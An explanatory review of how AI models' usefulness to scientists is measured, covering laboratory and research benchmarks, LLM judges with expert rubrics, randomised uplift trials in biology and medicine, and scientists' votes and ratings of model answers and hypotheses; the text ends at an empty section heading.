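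Checks and retries made a large difference in the retrosynthesis project. Only 29% of GPT-5's steps were valid, so three independent steps in a row would succeed about 2% of the time. It still solved 53 targets because the software checked its routes, reported the errors, kept the usable parts and let it try again, on average 47 times per target. But a retry helps only if the model does something different, and when leading models share a mistake, using one to check another may not reveal it.

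In the search for a metal complex, by contrast, a poor proposal wastes one calculation, good proposals stay in the prompt, and a single excellent candidate is enough. A low success rate is enough when proposals are easy to test, as with proofs that software can check.

Real laboratories can sometimes provide such conditions. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory on recipes for making protein without living cells. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the best one made the protein for about 40% less than the previous record. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that in another project, GPT-5's changes made a method for cloning DNA 79 times as efficient. The companies chose to publish these successes, so they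 don't show how often such projects succeed. They do show that a model scoring 0.69 on biology questions could contribute to substantial laboratory results.

### Written protocols and automatic graders

Much of the help scientists want from a model is advice, which no simulator can score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed long-form tasks as a cheaper substitute for uplift studies. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes prompts that ask for full instructions for a difficult laboratory job. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and would take an expert several hours to write.

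In their example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a weedkiller without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good plan puts the gene in the chloroplasts, small structures in plant cells that have their own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother, so pollen is unlikely to carry the gene to other plants.

Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. An LLM judge checks each plan from the lowest level up and stops at the first level the plan fails. Any score below 5 means the plan lacks something essential and would not work. The judge grades each plan ten times, and the final score is the median. Because one early omission can give an otherwise excellent plan a low score, the judge also awards partial credit for each correct element, wherever it appears in the rubric.

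The published results are for models from 2024. The judge passed 86% of the petunia plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Domain experts then used the same rubric to grade a small sample of the passing plans, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The rubric required the plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the gene into the chloroplast, but the judge had often accepted a generic description.

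The check exposed a serious weakness in the grader, but the experts saw only plans that had passed. The 70% therefore excludes plans the grader wrongly failed and is not its overall error rate. A downgraded plan may also have stayed above the pass mark. The institute's procedure draws only five passing plans per task, so if experts downgraded four of them, the true downgrade rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

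Pencharz and colleagues themselves ask whether naming the vector matters much. Its effect on usefulness depends on the reader. If an answer omits it, a plant geneticist could choose a suitable vector from memory, while a newcomer might be stuck for a week. A rubric gives the answer the same score in both cases.

Experts can tighten a rubric once they find such a gap, but they have to repeat most of that work for the next task. A rubric can also penalise a sound method that its writers did not think of, and the judge sometimes credited a plan with details it did not contain. A written plan also does not test what happens when the experiment fails and someone has to find out why. Long-form tasks may therefore be better substitutes for studies in which people write a plan or a program than for laboratory studies.

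### Raw data from the laboratory bench

Newer evaluations start from the material that scientists work with. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues that research rarely looks like a single factual question, because scientists have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next. The best model passed 36.1% of the benchmark's 750 tasks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*, and models did worse when they had to use documents, figures or complex data as well as text.

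OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, which covers simpler work, in November 2026. The company's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that charts and images chosen for publication may not show the ambiguity of everyday results. The benchmark's 100 routine tasks use raw data from real experiments, such as photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. The model has to interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

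DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on BioBasicsBench, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Astra scores about 96% on GPQA Diamond, so a model can answer nearly every question in a hard science exam and still lose a third of the points on routine laboratory data. Astra's large lead over Sol also shows that BioBasicsBench, unlike GPQA Diamond, still has plenty of room to measure progress.

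The errors would matter in a laboratory. In one task, Astra correctly saw two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, and so chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. A biologist might catch the miscount by glancing at the plate, but the mismatched samples could lead to days of work on the wrong bacteria. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model's judgement is reliable in the laboratory.

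### Choosing experiments in AI research

The strongest evidence that models can direct research comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results, separately from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model designs the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor. The eight tasks include choosing training text for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

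For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = time the expert needs to reach a score / time the model needs to reach it

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

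Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The multiplier rose steadily with the index, which is good evidence that research ability rises with benchmark scores. But before GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025, a gain of 4.6 points on the index went with a rise of only about 23% in the multiplier, and since then the same gain has gone with a doubling. A laboratory in 2025 could not have used the index to predict how much the next few points would raise the multiplier.

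Each task has a clear score that takes less than ten minutes to compute, which suits models. When the experimenters hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts who set the baseline could see their scores.

Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. None of the models' 540 submissions contained an original component, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this may reflect the tasks more than a limit of the models.

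The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal therefore compares a model with a person working alone, and does not test how well an expert would do with a model's help.

### Slow experiments and real instruments

*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) simulates a year of experiments in a greenhouse with four compartments, where a planting decision takes months to show results and can't be undone. Three low-cost models scored close to a standard grower's settings and clearly below Bayesian optimisation, a conventional statistical method for choosing the next trial. The models planted all the compartments in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. The result shows that an agent can collect feedback without using it, though stronger models might plan better.

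In AI Scientists' Last Exam, also from November 2026, seven models ran 4,079 experiments on real equipment in automated laboratories. One kind of task was to mix solutions to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation but 16.46 on the instruments, according to DeepTech深科技. When the recipe had eight ingredients, none of 54 attempts met the strict standard. All the projects in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation relied on calculated feedback, so their results may also overstate how well models would do at the bench.

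The organisers also tested recovery from errors by secretly making the pipetting inaccurate partway through. Models got back to the target in 12 of 20 runs. Gemini, which had the best score for optimisation on the instruments, failed in all three of its runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, noticed that the result had changed and concluded that something was wrong with the system. But it kept mixing old and new data and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the discrepancy, but took it for noise and never recovered. A model can detect an error without correcting it, and the formula for retries would then overstate its chances.

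*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a case in which a Google system did better. The system seemed to have found an improved molecule for binding a protein, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google's researchers still reviewed the designs and supervised the robot.

### Decisions taken from laboratory records

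*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tested whether models would make the decisions that working biologists had made. In each of its 20 tasks, a model receives the records that a laboratory had at a certain moment and must propose the next step. Each answer is graded on about 20 criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided, and the score is the share of criteria it meets. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%.

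On LabBench, answers from five models met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Results on TasteVal are much more favourable to Opus 5.5, perhaps because its tasks let a model try an idea, see the score and try again. LabBench allows one decision, and its answer key is correct only if the laboratory chose well. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, sells data of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it.

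Reilly and colleagues then added one sentence to each of five tasks in which every model had got the main decision wrong. In a task about how a drug kills cells, four of the five models had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The sentence added to this task was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With hints like this, Astra made the same decision as the laboratory in all five tasks, and its score on the drug task rose from 20% to 75%.

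A biologist working with the model might well supply such a sentence, so Astra's 40.8% could understate how well the two would decide together. But the company knew the answers when it wrote its hints, and a biologist in the middle of a project would have to work out what to say without them.

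## Randomised trials of people working with models

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use a model, give everyone the same task and compare the groups' results. This measures uplift directly. Benchmarks such as TasteVal and LabBench test a model without a scientist using it, so their scores can at best predict uplift.

### Why random assignment measures uplift

A laboratory could simply compare colleagues who use models with colleagues who don't, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose chemists who use a model finish 60% of their planned syntheses and the rest finish 45%. If the users are better organised and would have finished 55% anyway, only 5 of the 15 points come from the model. In general,

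difference between the groups = uplift + difference that would exist without the model

If a coin toss decides who gets the model, the last term is zero on average, because a well-organised chemist is equally likely to end up in either group. Chance can still make the groups differ, but the difference tends to shrink as the groups grow. Surveying scientists about how much time they save can't remove this term, since nobody can observe how the same week would have gone without the model.

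Random assignment is less useful if people don't stick to their groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may secretly use a model, which hides part of the model's effect. A company may also update the model halfway through the trial, so the result no longer describes a single version. Even a well-run trial is evidence only about particular people, tasks and models, and the guidelines advise against reading a single study as evidence about AI in general.

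### What a trial costs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical biology laboratory. One of the trial's leaders wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

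LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, according to the same post, so a trial is not always more expensive than a benchmark. But testers can reuse a benchmark on the next model, whereas a trial needs new participants. The post identifies skilled staff as the main bottleneck and proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Liao and Xiao similarly suggest checking cheap tests against user studies. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a smaller pilot at Los Alamos and report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that such studies can take months to plan.

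### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the interest in these trials came from one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. Some questions include images. Each question has a set of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. The sets in this and similar benchmarks have 4 to 10 statements, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

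In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that their average score was 22.2%. The result shows that a model can beat specialists at short, very hard written questions. Many people took it as a sign that models could also guide beginners through laboratory work. Subject experts and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial predicted that 12% of novices would complete its core tasks without models and 27% with them.

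### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

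From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless materials to represent stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

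Other results tended to favour the group with models, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The group with models also reached that goal about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

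Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The table shows what those ratios would mean for a task that 20% of beginners complete without a model.

| Ratio | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end) | 20% | 15% |
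| 1.00 (no effect) | 20% | 20% |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 20% | 28% |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 20% | 52% |

A rise from 20% to 28% would matter to anyone who trains new researchers, and the estimate makes some gain more likely than not. But the interval includes no effect and some harm, so the trial proves neither that models don't help in the laboratory nor that they produce a 40% relative gain. It is evidence against very large effects, such as a tripling of success.

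The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but only 6.6% of attempts without models succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power, when the test looks for a gain in one direction at the 5% level:

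*n* ≈ 6.2 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the success rates in the two groups. For rates of 6.6% and 12.3%, *n* is about 320, four times as many people as the trial had.

### Why high scores did not carry over

The participants' records suggest several reasons for the gap between models' benchmark scores and the modest results in the laboratory. Some errors came from the models, which often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

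Two in five model users also never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Using a model more may not be enough, however, since heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question. A novice may not know what to ask. Participants who had models found them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those who did not became more convinced that a model would have helped.

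### Biology at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a study that involved no physical work. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. One condition allowed only the internet, and the other also allowed several leading models from 2025.

The odds of a correct answer, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%, although the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each question.

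The groups were small, and only part of the study was randomised. Ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. This controls for differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Another 47 people, who could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without models, usually on a single computer task. On one of these tasks, the average score was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

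Models brought no gain on a long virology design problem. People scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that chance could explain. A plausible reason for the lack of gain is that everyone had received the paper containing the key method, so they had less use for a model's help in finding it. However, only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the instructions left out part of what the markers expected.

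### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the problems directly to the models, which often did better than the people using them.

| Problem set | People with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

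On the molecular biology questions, novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying a good model's answer. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But checking helps only if people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and these novices often could not. Participants with models were right only about 45% of the time even when they reported complete confidence.

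The comparison of people with models on Humanity's Last Exam, an apparent exception, favours the people. They could spend up to four hours on a question and search the web, and some came across the exam's questions online. The models received each question once, with no worked examples. Testing models alone gives them an advantage too, because every question is already complete and written down, whereas a scientist with a failed experiment has to write the question first.

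### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) examines what happens when people have to describe the problem themselves. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. For each, they chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

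The trial randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group given no model. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using models, so if a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. Using a model made no significant difference to whether people chose the right action, which they did about 43% of the time.

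The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions a condition while talking with a person | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Person names a condition in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information. Two people described the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

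People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA. The models usually passed, but their scores on the questions about a condition were largely unrelated to how well people did with the matching scenario. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions while users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

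The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some conditions had very few questions (only six for tinnitus), which makes their scores imprecise. With only three models, the comparison also mainly tests whether scores predict which medical topics will go well. The comparison is much stronger evidence against reading a score as the level of help a user will get.

Simulated patients did not predict the results either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. In scenarios where the simulated patients did ten points better at choosing the right action, real people tended to do only two or three points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. The simulated patients were also too consistent. In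 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

### How far patients resemble scientists

A chemist asking a model why a reaction failed faces some of the same difficulties as the people with headaches. The chemist has to decide which details to mention and may leave out the one that matters, such as a change of supplier. If the model offers several explanations, the chemist then has to choose among them.

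But a chemist knows the vocabulary and can often test an explanation with a calculation or a quick experiment. Scientists also use models repeatedly and can learn what to include, whereas each participant in the medical trial had only two scenarios. The size of the medical gap is therefore little help in estimating how large the gap would be for scientists.

But expertise may not remove the gap. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists with an AI system read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and worse than the system alone. Doctors are more like scientists than the general public is, because they are trained to describe a case fully and judge a suggestion.

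### Where the gains appear

| Trial | Task | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Bean and colleagues | Naming a relevant medical condition | About 47% | Under 34.5% |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two biology studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since models seemed to help people start and move through the steps more than they helped them finish. But the two studies also differ in their participants and in how they measured success, and getting one more question right is much easier than completing three difficult tasks.

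Participants in the medical trial only had to read and type, yet they gained nothing, so a simple division between written and physical work doesn't fully explain the results. The benefit may depend on how much of the problem a person has to put into words. The biology questions were already written in a form a model could answer. In the medical trial people had to decide what to tell the model, and in the laboratory they also had to notice what was happening in front of them and carry out the advice. If this is right, a benchmark score will be a better guide for a scientist who can paste in a complete problem than for one who is still working out what the problem is. No one has tested this explanation by varying only how the problem reaches the model.

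### Older models, novices and small samples

Defenders of benchmarks can object that all three trials used models that are now outdated. This objection is strongest against the laboratory trial, where some of the models' advice was wrong. Later models do much better on raw laboratory data, as GPT-6 Astra's lead on BioBasicsBench shows, and would probably make fewer such errors.

The objection is weaker for the medical trial. The models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. Newer models might still help people more if they asked about symptoms they had left out or explained which suggested condition was most likely. An exam that supplies every detail would not measure that improvement.

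A trial of novices can't show how much a working biologist would gain from a model. Experts may gain less than novices because they already know much of what a model can tell them, or more because they ask precise questions and catch mistakes. In the laboratory trial, prior experience in biology made no clear difference to the effect of models, but all the participants were close to beginners.

The laboratory trial had low statistical power, so its result shouldn't be treated as proof of no effect. Low power doesn't explain the medical result, because that trial had 600 answers in each group and the people with models did significantly worse at naming conditions.

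### Trials with working researchers

In two trials from 2026, researchers did their own kind of work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied computational reproducibility, which means whether running a paper's code on its data gives the published results again. People tried to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and social science, and took about half as long with an AI agent as without one. The true gain may be larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

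All five participants were co-authors of the paper, so they knew what the trial was testing and may have been unusually good at working with agents. Five people are also too few to represent researchers in general. Still, the trial offers the most direct support for benchmarks, because the agents had already done well on a benchmark that closely resembled the work, and the people doing that work gained from using them. On a corrected version of that benchmark, CORE-Bench, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 97.4%.

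The gain was smaller than the score might suggest. Agents could complete almost every benchmark task alone, but people still needed half their usual time. They may spend some of that time checking results. Nadgir and colleagues tested five agents repeatedly and found that they succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence did not distinguish right results from wrong ones, so a researcher could not use it to decide which results to check.

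Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a much larger trial. They took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) and randomly chose about half to receive feedback written by a language model. They emailed the feedback to the preprints' authors in June or August 2024. Over the next month, the preprints that received feedback had 12.55% more revisions than the others.

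The absolute increase was 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. This average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But the control group received no email, and a reminder about the paper could by itself have prompted some revisions. The trial also didn't measure whether the revisions improved the papers. It was large enough to detect a small effect, but counting revisions is a much less direct measure of usefulness than the hours that Nadgir and colleagues recorded.

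### Comparing one model with another

These trials mostly compare people who have a model with people who don't, and only the medical trial gave different models to separate groups. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. No group of people using these models exceeded 44.2%, and none differed significantly from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the trial would usually have detected a difference of about eight points, so the full 16-point gap between the best and worst models did not carry over to their users.

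Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Suppose 12% of beginners complete a laboratory task with one model and 15% with another. By the formula above, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about twenty times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had. METR notes that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place, but comparing models still requires enough people using each one. Researchers can therefore use trials to check whether a benchmark predicts large differences in usefulness, but trials are too expensive for ranking every new model.

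## Ratings and votes by scientists

Asking scientists to judge a model's output costs far less than a randomised trial and needs no answer key. A biologist can, for example, compare two summaries of a field or say whether a hypothesis is worth testing. These judgements come from the people who would use the output, but they measure usefulness only if scientists can tell, as they read an answer, how much it will help them.

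### How votes become a ranking

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on the answers. For each question, the site picks the 30 most relevant passages and abstracts and gives them to two randomly chosen models. Each model uses them to write an answer with citations, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researcher then votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both bad".

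Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a single strength and assuming that only the difference in strength between two models affects which one wins. SciArena reports strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then

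chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1,151 and the smaller o4-mini had 1,029, so the rating difference *d* is about 123. Then 10^(−123/400) is about 0.49, and the chance that a voter prefers o3's answer is 1/1.49, or 67%. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting each tie as half a win for each model.

The ratings can show which of two models researchers prefer, but not whether either gives good answers, because adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. If chemists preferred one model and ecologists another, the ranking would depend on how many of each had voted.

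### Who voted on SciArena, and on what

The first voters were 102 graduate students in engineering, healthcare, natural science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site is also open to the public, with a filter for suspicious voting patterns.

About a third of the questions were requests to explain a concept, a quarter were about the state of the art in a field, and 23% were about challenges and limitations, such as the difficulty of characterising large RNA molecules for use in therapies. Only 9% were about methods. The votes are therefore mostly evidence of how well models help with background reading, and provide little evidence of how well a model would help someone whose experiment had failed.

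Zhao and colleagues report 20,832 votes, of which 8% were ties and 3% were "both bad". A second expert who judged 400 of the comparisons agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. Voters who saw the same answers again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. The team also reviewed 133 votes from the public and considered 9% wrong. This is good consistency for such open questions, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two biologists can agree on an answer that misreports a paper neither has read.

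By January 2026, o3 led the 38 ranked models, followed by Claude 4.1 Opus with 1,126 points and GPT-5 with 1,123. GPT-5's rating was based on only 357 comparisons and has a sampling error of roughly 18 points, so o3's lead over it could be due to chance. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in the humanities and social sciences and Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare, but the rankings within each field are based on even fewer comparisons.

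The votes agree with closed-form results where differences between models are large. GPT-5 ranked above GPT-5 mini, which ranked far above GPT-5 nano, and larger versions of GPT-5 also did better on Song and colleagues' science questions. Llama 4 Scout, which dropped in the GPQA Diamond ranking when Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options, came last in the votes. The order is less predictable among the leading models. The older o3 ranked above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, although those two models had only about 200 comparisons each. These checks are rough, and researchers would need closed-form scores for all 38 models under the same conditions to find out whether such scores predict votes among the leaders.

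### Length, style and citations

Voters may reward an answer for its looks. SciArena removes bold text and bullet points, and Zhao and colleagues estimated what effect length still had by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in length

A positive γ means that, between equally strong models, the longer answer tends to win. It was 0.141 on SciArena, 0.25 on Chatbot Arena (a voting site for the general public) and 0.33 on Search Arena (a similar site for models that search the web).

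The number of citations in an answer hardly affected how SciArena's voters chose. Citations that supported the text raised an answer's chance of winning, while irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it by about as much. On Search Arena, even irrelevant citations helped. This suggests that researchers judge citations more carefully than the public does, although a language model, o4-mini, decided which citations supported the text.

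Voters may have good reason to prefer longer answers. The SciArena team read 200 comparisons between o3 and other leading models and found that o3 explained the cited papers in more depth, which takes more words. Correcting for length would therefore remove some of the credit for depth along with any reward for padding.

### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge new hypotheses. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited their authors to take part. A language model extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. Software discarded any background or puzzle that revealed a hypothesis.

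In the paper's example, the puzzle is why people jointly liable for a loan repay more often than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. For each puzzle, 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the human ones, and the author received five that differed clearly from each other.

Authors had to pass a short test on the criteria before rating each idea on four dimensions:

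- **Novelty:** how much the idea adds to the background.
- **Feasibility:** whether someone could design an experiment to test it.
- **Probability:** how likely it is to be true, before any test.
- **Adoption:** how willing the author would be to take it up.

6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. To see what made an idea attractive, Bao and colleagues compared ideas rated by the same person. An extra point for probability, on a scale from 1 to 9, went with a rise of 0.31 in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

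Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. When an idea was 0.2 closer to their own hypothesis, scientists rated it about 0.7 points higher for probability and 0.5 higher for feasibility, but 0.6 lower for novelty. Even when two ideas had equal ratings on all three, scientists rated their willingness to adopt the closer one about 0.26 higher, nearly as much as an extra point for probability would add.

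This preference may partly be sound judgement, since the authors had already studied their own hypotheses and had reason to think similar ones likely to be true. But it is a problem for measuring usefulness, because an idea the scientist has already had adds almost nothing, however much the scientist likes it.

The choice of raters also affects the results. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the models' ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality clearly lower. The difference in willingness was large in social science and very small in biology. A panel of graduate students, like SciArena's first voters, might therefore be more receptive than a panel of professors.

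Raters can judge only the ideas they see, so their ratings can miss the kinds of ideas that models rarely propose. Bao and colleagues used a separate classifier to look for null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, and found that every model proposed them less often than scientists did. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Bao and colleagues also analysed 39 million papers from medicine and social science, and reported that the share of abstracts with no null claims rose after the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone does not show that language models caused the rise.

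### Who did not answer

About 6% of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation took part. Bao and colleagues found no systematic difference between respondents and non-respondents in career length, publications, citations or earlier use of AI, and the two groups had almost the same mix of research topics. The main results did not change when they gave more weight to the kinds of scientist who rarely responded.

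These checks can't rule out a difference in attitude between respondents and non-respondents. Suppose half the scientists are enthusiastic about AI and half are sceptical, and that 9% of the enthusiasts respond but 3% of the sceptics do. The overall response rate would be 6%, and three quarters of respondents would be enthusiasts, even if the two groups had identical careers. The average ratings would be too favourable to the models. Comparisons between ideas rated by the same person are safer, because a generally generous or harsh attitude affects all five ideas.

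### Language models as substitutes for expert judges

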